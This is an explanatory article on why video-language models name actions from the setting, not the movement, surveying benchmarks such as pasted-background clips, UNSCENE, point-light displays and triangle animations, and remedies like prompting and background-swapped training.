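# Why vision-language models guess from the scene instead of tracking actions in video

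## How video-language models work and what a scene prior is

A video-language model is a neural network that takes a written question and frames sampled from a video, and answers in text. Such models can also caption clips and search footage. They can mistakenly use one part of what a video shows, such as the action, to answer a question about another, such as the place. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *MASH-VLM*, gave existing models a video of people boxing in a library, and the models said the place was a boxing ring. For a video of a snow-covered mountain with nobody in sight, the models reported a person skiing or snowboarding.

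Both clips illustrate UNSCENE, a benchmark of unusual and empty scenes. Both errors are action-scene hallucinations, in which a model reports an action because the scene suggests it, or a scene because the action suggests it. The boxing in the library clip led to a wrong answer about the place, while the mountain setting led to a report of an action that never happened. The second kind of error is more serious for anyone who wants to know what a person did. Following a clip through a model shows how it can arise.

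### From video to answer

*Test-Time Temporal Sampling for Efficient MLLM Video Understanding* (2025) describes the usual pipeline as picking a small number of frames, encoding each one as a set of vectors, joining those vectors to the text of the question, and generating the answer piece by piece. Suppose one of the boxers in the library throws a punch that lasts half a second.

The system first samples frames from the video. At one frame per second, a common setting, the punch has an even chance of falling between two frames. At two frames per second, it appears in one frame, which shows an arm in some position but no movement. At eight frames per second, it would appear in about four. Many systems also cap the total number of frames, so they sample longer videos more sparsely. With 64 frames spread over ten minutes, the gap between frames is more than nine seconds, and the punch has about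 a one in twenty chance of appearing in any of them.

*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests models on short events of this kind. The answers to 300 of its questions depended on 609 timed events, 87.7% of which lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models answered 39.6% of the full set of 1,000 questions correctly, while people answered 84.3% of a 200-question sample correctly. Sampling more frames per second helped some models considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9% at one frame per second to 38.3% at five, but did not improve further at eight or sixteen. Missing frames explain only some of the errors, however. Human reviewers judged that the frames sampled at eight per second held enough evidence to answer at least 278 of the 300 audited questions, yet the open models under review answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly.

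Problems also arise after sampling, in the next component, the image encoder. It divides each frame into small square patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. In *MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026), a model for live video, one frame gives a grid of about 40 by 40 patches. Many encoders process every frame separately, so the punch enters the model as a bent arm in one frame and perhaps a straight arm in another, and a later stage has to compare the frames to recover the movement. Other encoders combine frames earlier. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, merges every two consecutive frames when it cuts them into patches, according to *TimeLens* (2025). At two frames per second, each merged pair spans a second, so the single frame with the punch shares its vectors with a frame without it.

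A small connecting network converts the encoder's output into visual tokens, which are vectors that the language model reads alongside words. Each token represents a patch of a frame, or a summary of several patches or frames. In Qwen3-VL, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL, this connector compresses each two-by-two block of patch features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The model also receives a written timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before the tokens for each step in time. The timestamp gives only the time, so any information about the arm has to come from the visual tokens.

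Even ten frames of 1,600 patches would make 16,000 tokens, so most systems pool them, usually by averaging neighbours. Averaging over space blurs small things. If four patches become one token, a fist that fills one patch contributes a quarter of the result. Averaging over time affects movement more directly. If a model averages eight frames and the arm is straight in only one, that posture contributes an eighth of the average, while the bookshelves behind it contribute the same values in all eight frames. A plain average is also the same when the frames run backwards, so it cannot distinguish throwing a punch from pulling the arm back. Some designs add tokens that record the difference between neighbouring frames, as Bae and colleagues do alongside changes to attention and position coding.

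Pooling is sometimes a good trade-off, though. *VideoChat3* (2026) describes an encoder that compresses video fourfold over time, so it can take in nearly four times as many frames. It outperformed the encoder it was built from in every category of video task tested, and its developers attribute the whole gain to the extra frames. Four blurred frames of a half-second punch may well be more useful than one sharp frame. But harsher compression lowers accuracy. In a comparison in *From Overhead to Memory* (2026), six methods that kept only an eighth of the visual tokens lowered a model's score on finding the moment of a described event from 56.0 to between 37.1 and 51.1. Scores on general video questions also fell, so the loss was not limited to movement.

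The language model comes last and writes the answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, based on the question, the visual tokens and the words it has already written. If an answer begins "A man on a golf course is", the model uses those words when it predicts the verb. By this point, the punch, step or swing may remain only as a small difference among a few visual tokens, while the setting is present in nearly all of them.

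### The scene prior

The scene prior is the probability a model gives to an action because of the setting alone, before it takes the movement into account. (The same definition covers goals and beliefs.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how such a prior ought to combine with what the video shows:

P(action | scene, motion) ∝ P(motion | action) × P(action | scene)

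The left side is the probability of an action given both the setting and the movement. On the right, P(action | scene) is the scene prior, and P(motion | action) is the probability of seeing this movement if the person is performing that action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the product for each candidate action and then scales the results to add up to one.

The formula assumes that the movement depends only on the action, not on the place. Without this assumption, the first factor would have to be P(motion | action, scene). The assumption is roughly true for swinging a golf club and less true for walking, since people walk differently on ice than on grass. The formula describes what an ideal observer would conclude, so it can serve as a standard for judging a video-language model, but the model has no component that carries out this multiplication.

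*Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that labels a video "golf swinging" because the background is a golf course, although the person is walking. Suppose swinging a club and walking are the only candidates, and the setting gives them prior probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, or odds of 19 to 1 for swinging. Suppose also that the movement in the full video is 30 times as probable if the person is walking as it is if they are swinging. The combined odds are then 30 to 19 for walking, a probability of 30/49, or about 0.61. If the model keeps only enough of the movement evidence to favour walking by 3 to 1, the combined odds become 3 to 19, and the probability of walking drops to 3/22, or about 0.14.

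| Movement evidence for walking | Probability of walking | More probable action |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 1 | 0.61 | walking |
| 19 to 1 | 0.50 | neither |
| 3 to 1 | 0.14 | swinging a club |
| 1 to 1 (no information) | 0.05 | swinging a club |

The prior is the same in every row. Whether it leads to a right or a wrong answer depends on how much information about the movement reaches the language model. Losing even a few frames can greatly weaken the evidence. If three frames each provide independent evidence favouring walking by about 3.1 to 1, together they favour it by about 30 to 1. A model that keeps only one of those frames is left with about 3 to 1.

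### When relying on the setting is an error

Using the setting is often reasonable. If 95 of every 100 people in videos of golf courses are swinging a club, "swinging" is the best guess for a viewer who has seen almost none of the movement. People also use the setting. In *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025) showed 28 people videos of 50 actions and asked them to choose among five labels. The participants were right 98% of the time with the full video, 94% with only the body visible and 76% with only the background. A standard neural network, trained on full frames and tested on the same choices, scored 40% with only the background and 20%, which is chance, with only the body.

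Part of that collapse may have occurred because images of a body on a black background were absent from the network's training data. But the body did contain information about the action that a network could learn. A second network, which processed body and background in separate streams and had to classify the action from each, reached 62.5% on the body alone.

The error, then, is relying on the setting when the video contains enough movement to show that something else is happening. A prior can also be wrong about the world. Golfers spend most of a round walking, but people who film golf tend to film the swing, so a figure like 0.95 would describe a collection of videos better than it describes golf courses. Even when a model has lost the movement, its answer could still reflect the uncertainty. Answering only "he is swinging a club" leaves out the one-in-seven chance that he is walking.

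Static cues and background bias are related to the scene prior but distinct from it. A static cue is anything visible in a single frame, such as the background, objects or clothing. Li and colleagues point out that swimsuits and guitars can mislead as easily as a golf course can, since people swim without swimsuits and hold guitars without playing them. In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) use the term "background bias" for cases where the place in particular drives the prediction.

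A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the question is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the textbook example of a classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails on a cow at the beach, because it relied heavily on the grass. Grass is a static cue in any photograph, but it becomes a shortcut only because it correlates with the label "cow".

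A scene prior is also different from a social stereotype, which is a belief about a group of people rather than a place. Inferring that someone is treating a patient because they are in a hospital ward relies on a scene prior. If a model infers that a woman in the ward is a nurse and a man is a doctor, it is relying on a stereotype, and it would make the same inference about them in a car park. Clothing can contribute to both kinds of error, so a test that changes people's clothes along with the room can't distinguish between them.

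A model can omit, misname or invent an action, and the prior contributes to each error differently. A model omits an action when it denies that the action took place. For example, one model that Bae and colleagues tested on a video of a person doing parkour in a restroom answered that nobody was doing parkour. A model misnames an action when it calls the golfer's walk a swing, and invents one when it puts a skier on the empty mountain. The benchmark *VidHalluc* (2024) groups misnamed and invented actions together as action hallucination, but misnaming calls for comparing one action with another, while invention calls for comparing an action with no action at all. A question such as "What is the person doing?" excludes the possibility that nothing is happening, whatever the video shows.

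### From action classifiers to today's models

Earlier systems called action classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list instead of writing text, also guessed from the scene. In *Human Action Recognition without Human*, He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016) used UCF101, a standard collection of YouTube clips with 101 action labels, and blacked out the centre of each frame, where the person usually was. Their classifier still identified the action in 47.4% of the test videos, compared with 56.9% when only the centre was visible and 84.3% with whole frames. Part of a person still showed in 29% of the masked test videos, so the 47.4% figure somewhat overstates what the classifier could do from the background alone.

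In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019), Choi, Gao and colleagues tested how well places alone predict the actions in UCF101. They froze a network trained to recognise places and trained only a simple classifier on top to predict the action from the place features. The classifier was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. Following earlier work, they measured a dataset's scene bias as the logarithm of the ratio between the two accuracies, which for UCF101 is log(59.7/1.0) = 4.09. A dataset in which places carried no information about actions would score zero. As an example of the harm, they note that a biased network may label a man singing on a baseball field as playing baseball.

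*Only Time Can Tell* (2019) questioned the finding that classifiers did better when they received motion features. It argued that such results depended on which action categories the datasets happened to contain, so it picked out the categories that nobody can recognise without information about time.

Today's models answer in free text and learn from far more data, but they still depend on the setting. In *MoHallBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured P(action | scene) by dividing the number of times an action occurs in a type of place by the number of all actions recorded there, using counts from Charades, a collection of videos of everyday activities. They then asked Qwen3-VL about actions that were absent from a clip. The model correctly rejected 89.4% of these actions when they were rare in that kind of place, but 47.6% when they were common there. Chen and colleagues also asked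 each question in a negated form, to catch models that tend to say yes. The average over both forms fell from 66.2% for rare actions to 48.6% for common ones, which is about chance. Even the "common" actions made up at most 6% of those recorded in their settings, so the effect does not need a prior as lopsided as the golf course's.

The count, however, doesn't separate actions that are common in kitchens because of the setting from those that are common everywhere. Among actions with high probability in their setting, Qwen3-VL scored 66.6% on those specific to the place and only 41.7% on generally frequent ones, which Chen and colleagues say include picking something up, putting it down and entering. They suggest that actions tied to a place require stronger visual confirmation. Another reason may be that picking something up is a small, quick movement, which sparse frames and pooled tokens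 preserve badly.

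## Tests in which the setting points to the wrong action

When a model correctly labels a golfer's swing on a golf course, it could have relied on the swing or on the course. Most test videos have this ambiguity, because people mostly do things in the usual places. Researchers resolve this with cue conflict. They build or find a video in which the movement suggests one action and the setting suggests another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court, and check which action the model names.

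A model can name either action by luck, so researchers compare how often it names each one over many clips. They also need to count the answers that fit neither the setting nor the movement. If most of the model's mistakes name the action that belongs to the setting, the setting is the likely cause, but if they are spread over unrelated actions, the model has probably failed to make out the clip. In terms of Bayes' rule, the scene prior favours one action and the movement favours the other, but a viewer who has seen enough of the movement should name the person's action almost every time.

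### People pasted onto other backgrounds

*Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, 2022) introduced HAT, a toolkit that automatically makes videos in which the setting points to the wrong action. HAT cuts the people out of one video, paints over the people in a second, and puts the cut-out figures on the second video's background. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky used it to analyse 74 classifiers trained on Kinetics, a large collection of short clips with action labels.

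Kobayashi and colleagues later applied the toolkit to TimeSformer, a classifier that got 91.8% of ordinary UCF101 clips right. When the backgrounds were swapped, it identified the person's action in 19.6% of clips. They also compared its results on swapped clips for two groups of 13 actions. It identified 23.6% of the actions that people struggle to recognise without several frames, and 11.7% of those that people recognise easily even with the frames shuffled. The classifier may have learned more about movement where a still picture was not enough to identify the action.

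Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, gave the pasted clips to video-language models as well. They scored two rates. One is the share of clips in which the model names the pasted person's action, and the other is the share in which it names the action from the video that supplied the background. (Kobayashi and colleagues describe the background rate as a share of the wrong answers only, so the two papers' background figures are not comparable.)

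The models had to identify the action being performed from five options: the person's action, the action that matched the background and three unrelated actions picked at random. The last column below is 100% minus the two published rates.

| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Unrelated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 45.73% | 48.39% | 5.88% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.29% | 48.84% | 10.87% |
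| Slow-Only | 35.81% | 55.41% | 8.78% |
| CLIP | 29.25% | 53.66% | 17.09% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.46% | 58.91% | 15.63% |

InternVL3 is an open video-language model from 2025, and its 78B and 8B versions have 78 billion and 8 billion parameters. Slow-Only is a video classifier. CLIP and SigLIP2 match single images to text, so Zhou and colleagues gave them only the middle frame of each clip. Every model in the table chose the action suggested by the background more often than the one the person was doing, although the gap was small for the largest model.

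Going from 8 to 78 billion parameters raised the rate at which the model chose the person's action by 5.44 points and lowered the rate at which it chose the background's action by only 0.45. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from choosing unrelated options less often. The larger model was better at ruling out the three options unrelated to the clip, but hardly better at deciding between the other two.

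When Zhou and colleagues gave InternVL3 more frames per clip, it named the person's action more often and the action suggested by the background less often, as expected if the errors come partly from missing evidence of movement. This also makes it harder to compare kinds of model, because CLIP and SigLIP2 had no movement to use. They named the background's action more often, but that doesn't show that they would ignore movement if they had it.

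Some backgrounds misled CLIP far more than others. Zhou and colleagues also ran CLIP with all 400 Kinetics labels as choices. Overall, it named the person's action in 4.32% of clips and the background's in 15.07%. But when the background came from a video of someone presenting a weather forecast, CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" 89.09% of the time. For backgrounds from videos of decorating a Christmas tree, cutting pineapple, ice skating and cleaning a toilet, it gave the matching answer between 68% and 75% of the time. It never gave the matching answer for backgrounds from videos of ballet, clarinet playing and foot washing. People play the clarinet in concert halls, in bedrooms and outdoors, so no setting strongly suggests a clarinet. A model that names the background's action in a modest share of clips overall can still do so in nearly all clips with a particular background.

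### Telling the model to ignore the background

A model might rely on the background because its prompt doesn't tell it not to. Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small closed model that OpenAI released in 2024. They tried four prompts of their own, then had another model, GPT-4.1, write 20 more, one at a time. They tested each new prompt on GPT-4o mini and gave GPT-4.1 the two rates before it wrote the next one.

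| Prompt | Person's action | Background's action | Unrelated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 39.14% | 51.40% | 9.46% |
| Each choice begins "a video of a human" | 33.93% | 46.65% | 19.42% |
| Attend only to the person | 40.92% | 46.99% | 12.09% |
| Attend only to the background | 35.82% | 52.95% | 11.23% |
| Best prompt written by GPT-4.1 | 46.70% | 41.55% | 11.75% |

Asking GPT-4o mini to judge by the background raised its background rate by only 1.55 points over the neutral question. The model already answered the neutral question much as it did when told to disregard the person.

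The reworded choices show why both rates matter. They cut background answers by 4.75 points, which looks like progress, but answers that matched the person fell by 5.21 points. The model had moved towards unrelated actions. The instruction to attend only to the person did better, lowering the background rate by 4.41 points and raising the person rate by 1.78. (The paper's text credits this prompt with the 4.75-point drop, but its detailed results assign that figure to the reworded choices.)

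GPT-4.1's best prompt began "Ignore where the video takes place" and lowered the background rate by 9.85 points. With it, GPT-4o mini finally named the person's action more often than the background's. Results did not improve steadily from round to round. All 20 prompts asked for essentially the same thing, but their results fell into two separate groups, ten with person rates of 39% to 41% and ten with rates of 45% to 47%. All eight prompts that opened with "Ignore" or "Disregard" were in the better group. One that ended by telling the model not to use any background information was in the worse group, with a background rate of 50.26%. The wording therefore matters a good deal, in ways that would be hard to predict. Even with the best prompt, the model still answered with the background's action in about two clips out of five, which suggests that misunderstanding the task is only part of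 the problem.

### Training on swapped backgrounds

Another remedy is to break the link between place and action in the training data. Zhou and colleagues tried this on classifiers, which take much less compute to train than video-language models. They trained versions of Slow-Only from scratch on 24,668 clips of 50 Kinetics actions. They then trained them again with an equal number of extra clips, made by placing the person from each original in front of an unrelated photograph of a place.

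Five versions of the network differed in their input. One received whole frames, and one received only the person against a black background. Two had separate branches for the whole frame and the person, and combined them partway through by either adding or stacking their features. The last version received whole frames but learned how heavily to weight the person against the background. Each cell gives the result before and after the extra clips.

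| Network | Ordinary clips correct | Pasted clips: person's action | Pasted clips: background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frames | 49.94% → 46.56% | 9.62% → 14.73% | 23.42% → 14.41% |
| Person only | 23.46% → 23.26% | 23.34% → 21.89% | 2.09% → 2.17% |
| Two branches, added | 52.16% → 39.72% | 12.76% → 24.27% | 20.36% → 7.65% |
| Two branches, stacked | 51.51% → 42.98% | 12.80% → 23.18% | 19.80% → 8.57% |
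| Learned weighting | 52.03% → 23.86% | 12.76% → 22.54% | 19.64% → 1.85% |

Before the extra clips were added, the branched and weighted networks did slightly better than the plain one on every measure. Their accuracy on ordinary clips was about two points higher, and their background error rate was three to four points lower. The extra clips cut background errors much further in every network whose input included a background, but they lowered accuracy on ordinary clips by amounts ranging from 3.4 points for the plain network to 28 for the weighted one.

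The background does predict the action in ordinary clips, so a network that learns to ignore it loses a useful cue along with a misleading one. The weighted network scored 23.86% on ordinary clips, almost the same as the network that was never shown a background, so it had apparently learned to ignore the background. That score is low, even with 50 actions to choose from. These networks recognised people's movements poorly and had been relying on the setting to compensate. However, they were small and were given eight frames per clip, so a large video-language model might not lose as much accuracy on ordinary clips by ignoring the background.

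### Clothing and held objects

A model can give the answer that matches the pasted person without following the movement, because the cut-out also includes the person's helmet or swimsuit and often the object in their hands. For example, a model that labels anyone in a chef's hat as cooking would do well on pasted clips of cooks. Predicting an action from such cues is called foreground bias, and a test that changes only the background can't detect it.

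Li and colleagues built a pair of tests to separate the two biases. The first, SCUBA, keeps the moving people from a clip and replaces the background with a photograph of a place, a computer-generated painting or a pattern of wavy stripes. A classifier that depends on the background should do badly on it. The second, SCUFO, repeats one random frame from a SCUBA clip so that nothing moves. Only the look of the person and the objects is left to identify the action, so a high score on SCUFO is a sign that the classifier relies on it.

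Swin-T, a video classifier, was right on 73.95% of ordinary Kinetics clips, 41.74% of SCUBA clips and 18.17% of SCUFO clips. Li and colleagues found that it got the moving SCUBA clip right and its frozen SCUFO partner wrong in 25.93% of pairs, which leaves 15.81% in which it got both right. So for about 38% of the moving clips it classified correctly, it was also right on the frozen version. Some of these answers may be justified, because a frozen frame still shows posture, and a drawn bow is decent evidence of archery. But if the test had only swapped backgrounds, all of them would have been counted as recognition of the moving person.

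Reducing one bias can increase the other. FAME, an earlier training method, isolates the moving regions of a video and puts them on new backgrounds. It raised Swin-T's SCUBA score to 48.79%, but also raised its SCUFO score to 21.27%. Li and colleagues' own method, StillMix, finds single frames from which a network can easily guess an action and blends them into training videos of any action, without changing the videos' labels. With StillMix, Swin-T scored 44.10% on SCUBA and only 5.51% on SCUFO. Unlike training with Zhou and colleagues' swapped backgrounds, StillMix barely reduced accuracy on ordinary clips, which was 73.86%.

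Another test puts the misleading cue in the foreground. Li and colleagues took clips of people moving in front of stripes and inserted a motionless figure from a different video, so that the still person suggested one action and the moving person another. Swin-T did about 5% worse than on similar clips without the extra figure. FAME did not reduce this drop, while StillMix reduced it to about 2%. The extra figure may also interfere with classification or cover part of the movement, so some of the drop may be unrelated to clothing or objects.

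All of these scores come from classifiers. For video-language models, Zhou and colleagues' person rates are best read as upper limits on how often the models used movement, because an unknown share of those answers came from clothes and objects.

### The objection that pasted figures look unnatural

Pasted figures may have ragged edges, lighting from the wrong side, or feet that float above the floor. A model trained on real footage might fail on such clips for reasons that have little to do with the scene prior. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that results on synthetic clips might not follow real-world trends.

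The pattern of errors is evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that the model failed to make out the figure and guessed. InternVL3-78B was wrong on 54.27% of the pasted clips. Random guessing would have spread those errors evenly over the four wrong choices, at about 13.6% each. Instead, the model chose the background's action on 48.39% of the clips and each unrelated action on about 2%.

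It is harder to dismiss the possibility that bad cut-outs weaken the evidence of movement, so that the same prior determines the answer more often, as it did with the golfer. People can still see the movement. Li and colleagues asked online workers whether SCUBA clips showed the labelled action, and the majority of three workers recognised it in 96% of the clips made from UCF101 and 85% of those made from Kinetics. But the workers only had to confirm a named action, which is easier than choosing a label, and people may cope with ragged edges better than networks do.

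Tests on pasted clips may exaggerate how often a model errs on real footage. Li and colleagues also tested Swin-T on ARAS, a set of natural videos of actions in rare scenes, and it got 60.17% right. That is 14 points below its score on ordinary Kinetics clips, while its score on the pasted SCUBA clips was 32 points below. The comparison is loose because ARAS and SCUBA contain different clips, and a rare scene need not suggest another action.

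Another way to avoid cut-outs is to render the person and the place together. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) used computer-generated videos of the same actions in an autumn park, a grey plaza and a bright stadium, and found that accuracy on some actions, including golf and celebrating, varied significantly with the background. These videos are artificial too, so a convincing answer to the objection has to come from natural video.

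### Unusual places and empty ones

The UNSCENE benchmark contains only natural clips, which Bae and colleagues collected by hand from YouTube. It has 719 clips of actions in unusual places, such as boxing in a library or kicking a ball on a basketball court, and 601 clips of places with nobody in them. The average clip lasts 17.8 seconds.

To write the questions, Bae and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo, a language model, the name of each scene but no images, and asked for four actions likely to happen there. For the basketball court, it suggested dunking, throwing a ball, a lay-up and crossover dribbling. They picked one suggestion at random and wrote a pair of yes/no questions, one about the true action and one about the suggested action. They did the same for places, so the clip of someone kicking a ball might also come with a question about a soccer field. Each unusual clip has one pair about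 the action and one about the place, and each empty clip has one pair about actions. There are 4,078 questions in all.

A model scores a point only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly. If it answers "yes" with probability *a* when "yes" is correct and with probability *b* when "no" is correct, and the two answers are independent, its expected score is *a*(1 − *b*). Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and always answering "yes" scores 0. A model that answers "yes" 94% of the time regardless of the question scores 0.94 × 0.06, or about 6%.

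| Model | Empty places: action | Unusual places: action | Unusual places: place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 15.31% | 5.84% | 5.98% | 9.04% |
| Chat-UniVi | 6.66% | 22.53% | 23.37% | 17.52% |
| VideoChat | 33.61% | 22.11% | 24.20% | 26.64% |
| ST-LLM | 24.79% | 44.37% | 36.30% | 35.15% |
| VideoChat2 | 30.78% | 42.00% | 51.04% | 41.27% |
| MASH-VLM | 54.91% | 38.39% | 80.25% | 57.85% |

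Several of these scores are below chance, which failing to see the video can't explain by itself. A model that scores this low must give the same answer to both questions most of the time, most likely because it tends to say yes, although a tendency to say no would produce the same score. Video-ChatGPT's 5.84% on actions is therefore weak evidence of what it took from the scene.

Bae and colleagues also asked each model to describe the clips in detail, which it couldn't do by just saying "yes", and had GPT-3.5 grade the descriptions from 0 to 5. When the actions took place in unusual places, no model scored high for describing them. Video-ChatGPT scored 2.5, and the other five models scored between 2.1 and 2.8. Video-ChatGPT had come last on the paired questions about these actions but beat two models here, so its readiness to say "yes" probably caused much of its deficit on the paired questions.

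ST-LLM and VideoChat2 are more informative, since both scored well above 25% on actions in unusual places. They still failed on more than half of the pairs, which used natural footage with no pasted figures. MASH-VLM, which Bae and colleagues designed to keep information about movement and appearance separate, has by far the best average. Its gains came from naming the place and recognising when it was empty. It scored below both ST-LLM and VideoChat2 on actions in unusual places. No model reached 45% in that category, which is the closest to the question of what a person did.

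UNSCENE includes no clips of the same actions in their usual places and no false questions about actions unrelated to the scene, so its scores can't show how many errors the setting caused and how many the models would have made anyway. The pasted clips provide a comparison through the three unrelated choices but lack natural images, so the two kinds of test together give stronger evidence than either does alone.

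### Natural clips in which the expected action never happens

In *Learning to Deny*, Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026) collected YouTube clips that show the usual place, people and objects for an action but not the action itself. In some clips, little happens, as when a person is near a piano without playing it. In others, people do something else that fits the setting, such as dribbling and passing on a basketball court without dunking. Models chose from 11 options, which included the expected action and the correct answer, "none".

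The best model, VideoLLaMA3-7B, was right on 51.5% of the 3,549 test clips. Most models scored between 20% and 35%, and GPT-4o mini scored 21.5%. When the action did take place, most models recognised it more than 90% of the time. People were right 86.6% of the time, although they had the simpler task of judging whether one named action was absent.

A model that rarely answers "none" could get such scores even if the setting had no influence on it. To check for this, Abdullah and colleagues replaced the expected action in the list with a random one. Accuracy rose, often to nearly the level the models reached on clips that did contain the action. So the models could choose "none", but mostly failed to when the list included an action that suited the scene.

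Abdullah and colleagues also tested for a tendency to agree by asking a separate yes/no question about each clip. Models that had chosen wrongly from the list were more likely to answer "yes" to the absent action, usually by 20 to 60 percentage points. They also answered "yes" more often when their wrong choice had been the expected action than when it had been a random one. A general tendency to agree would not depend on which wrong answer a model had picked. So agreement and reliance on the setting overlap, and part of the apparent agreeableness in UNSCENE may also have come from the scene.

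Model size mattered more here than with pasted figures. Qwen2.5-VL scored 19.8% with 3 billion parameters, 25.1% with 7 billion and 45.7% with 72 billion. Perhaps larger models are better at using a "none" option, which Zhou and colleagues did not offer. Having models write out their reasoning before answering had mixed effects. It raised Ovis2.5-9B's score from 34.1% to 40.4%, but the reasoning version of Kimi-VL scored 20.9%, against 29.6% for the ordinary version. Abdullah and colleagues observed that in reasoning models, the reasoning often led to the most plausible action for the setting.

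The models in all these tests are now fairly old. Those in UNSCENE date from 2023 to 2025, and those that Abdullah and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues tested ten models on everyday clips from Charades, including a newer open model, Molmo-2-8B, which its developers described in January 2026. Molmo-2-8B correctly confirmed 91.2% of the actions that took place. For absent actions that were typical of the room, it averaged 57.0% over the plain and negated questions, where always answering "yes" would score 50%. The best of the ten, Perception-LM-8B, reached 73.3%.

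Molmo-2 did much better, at 78.2%, when it could choose among the true action, a typical action that did not happen, a random one and "none". The conflict here is milder than in a video of a violinist on a baseball field, because the true action is usually also normal in that room. But the result suggests that a newer model often picks the real action over the expected one when both are options, and does worse when it must say that the expected action did not happen. None of these studies tested a closed model from 2026.

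## Tests that leave only the movement

When a model labels a pasted clip with the background's action, it may have detected the movement but given the setting more weight, or it may not have detected the movement at all. Removing the setting helps separate these explanations. In the golf example, the movement favored walking by 3 to 1, which was too weak to outweigh the golf course. If the same person moved against a blank background, with no club or golf clothes, and the two actions started out equally probable, the same evidence would give walking a probability of 0.75. A model that retains even a little information about the movement should therefore beat chance when nothing else suggests an answer.

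Near-chance scores are harder to interpret. Videos without a setting look unlike ordinary footage, so a model may fail on them for other reasons.

### People reduced to moving dots

A point-light display shows a person as a few dots on the joints, moving against an empty background. The psychologist Gunnar Johansson showed in 1973 that people readily see a moving body in these dots. *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) uses displays made from motion-capture recordings of real people. It includes 158 clips that each show one person doing something like dancing, boxing or sweeping a floor, and 70 clips of social interactions, such as shaking hands or quarrelling.

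Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, answered two kinds of question, one about the action and one about the intention behind it, each with three options. The wrong options came from unrelated groups of actions, so "sit down" and "squat down" never appeared together. Random guessing would score 33.3%. The models averaged 37.6% on the solo clips and 35.1% on the interactions, while people scored at least 93% on both. The human figures come from only two people, but the gap is too large for the small sample to matter much.

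Kadambi and colleagues write that every model beat chance, but their detailed results contradict this. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 29.1% of the solo actions, and Claude Opus 4.1 named 25.7% of the interactions. A model that guessed on 158 clips would usually score between about 26% and 41%. Only two solo scores were clearly above that range, GPT-4o's 44.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's 45.6%, both for intentions.

However, the models received very little movement. Their input was eight consecutive frames from the middle of each clip, at 128 by 128 pixels. At 30 frames per second, eight frames cover about a quarter of a second, which is less time than one walking step takes. The comparison with people is fair only if the people saw equally short excerpts.

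A model may also fail to see a body in the dots, so it can't follow the limbs. In one example from *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), Gemini 2.0 mistook a still point-light figure for a constellation. Later versions recognised the body, but tilting the picture by 20 degrees disrupted all the models shown, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) removes even the dots on the joints. Every frame of its 451 videos looks like random noise. A word or object becomes visible only because the noise inside its outline moves one way and the noise outside moves the other way or, in some videos, because only part of the noise moves. People identified 98% of the hidden contents, while every model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0%. But the specks of noise are only one to three pixels wide, so sparse sampling and pooling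 could easily destroy the pattern before it reaches the language model. Most of the videos also hide words or objects, so the 0% scores are weak evidence of how well a model would follow a person's arm.

### Triangles that coax and mock

Movement can also suggest what someone wants. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) recounts that viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. The Frith-Happé animations, a later set of films of two triangles, use this effect as a test. In some films, one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives the other. In others, one chases or follows the other, and in a third group both drift at random.

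*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on four films of each kind. Each model described what happened in its own words. Three other language models then scored each description on two scales from earlier psychological research. The first rated how much intention the description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5, and the second rated how well it fitted the intended story, from 0 to 3.

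On the films of coaxing, mocking and deceiving, the nine models averaged 2.31 for intention, compared with 4.3 for typical adults in a 2002 study. They averaged 0.94 for fit, compared with 1.7. Intention scores ranged from 1.00 for Grok 4.3 to 3.08 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 3.00 for GPT-5.5, 2.92 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 2.67 for Claude Opus 4.7. The average intention score was 1.97 on the chasing films and 0.92 on the random ones. The models usually described the triangles as acting on purpose, but barely distinguished coaxing from chasing.

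Zhang and colleagues showed the models each film as a single image, a four-by-four grid of 16 frames, rather than as video. The films last about 20 seconds, so more than a second passed between frames, and a brief nudge or hesitation could happen between frames and be missed. The models also had difficulty reading the grid. Five of the nine attributed the most intention to the coaxing films, less to the chasing films and the least to the random ones when the frames were numbered in order, but none did when the frames had no numbers. In a small preliminary test on three films, Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions of the grid got scores about 86% similar to those for the actual video, but Zhang and colleagues made this comparison only for that model.

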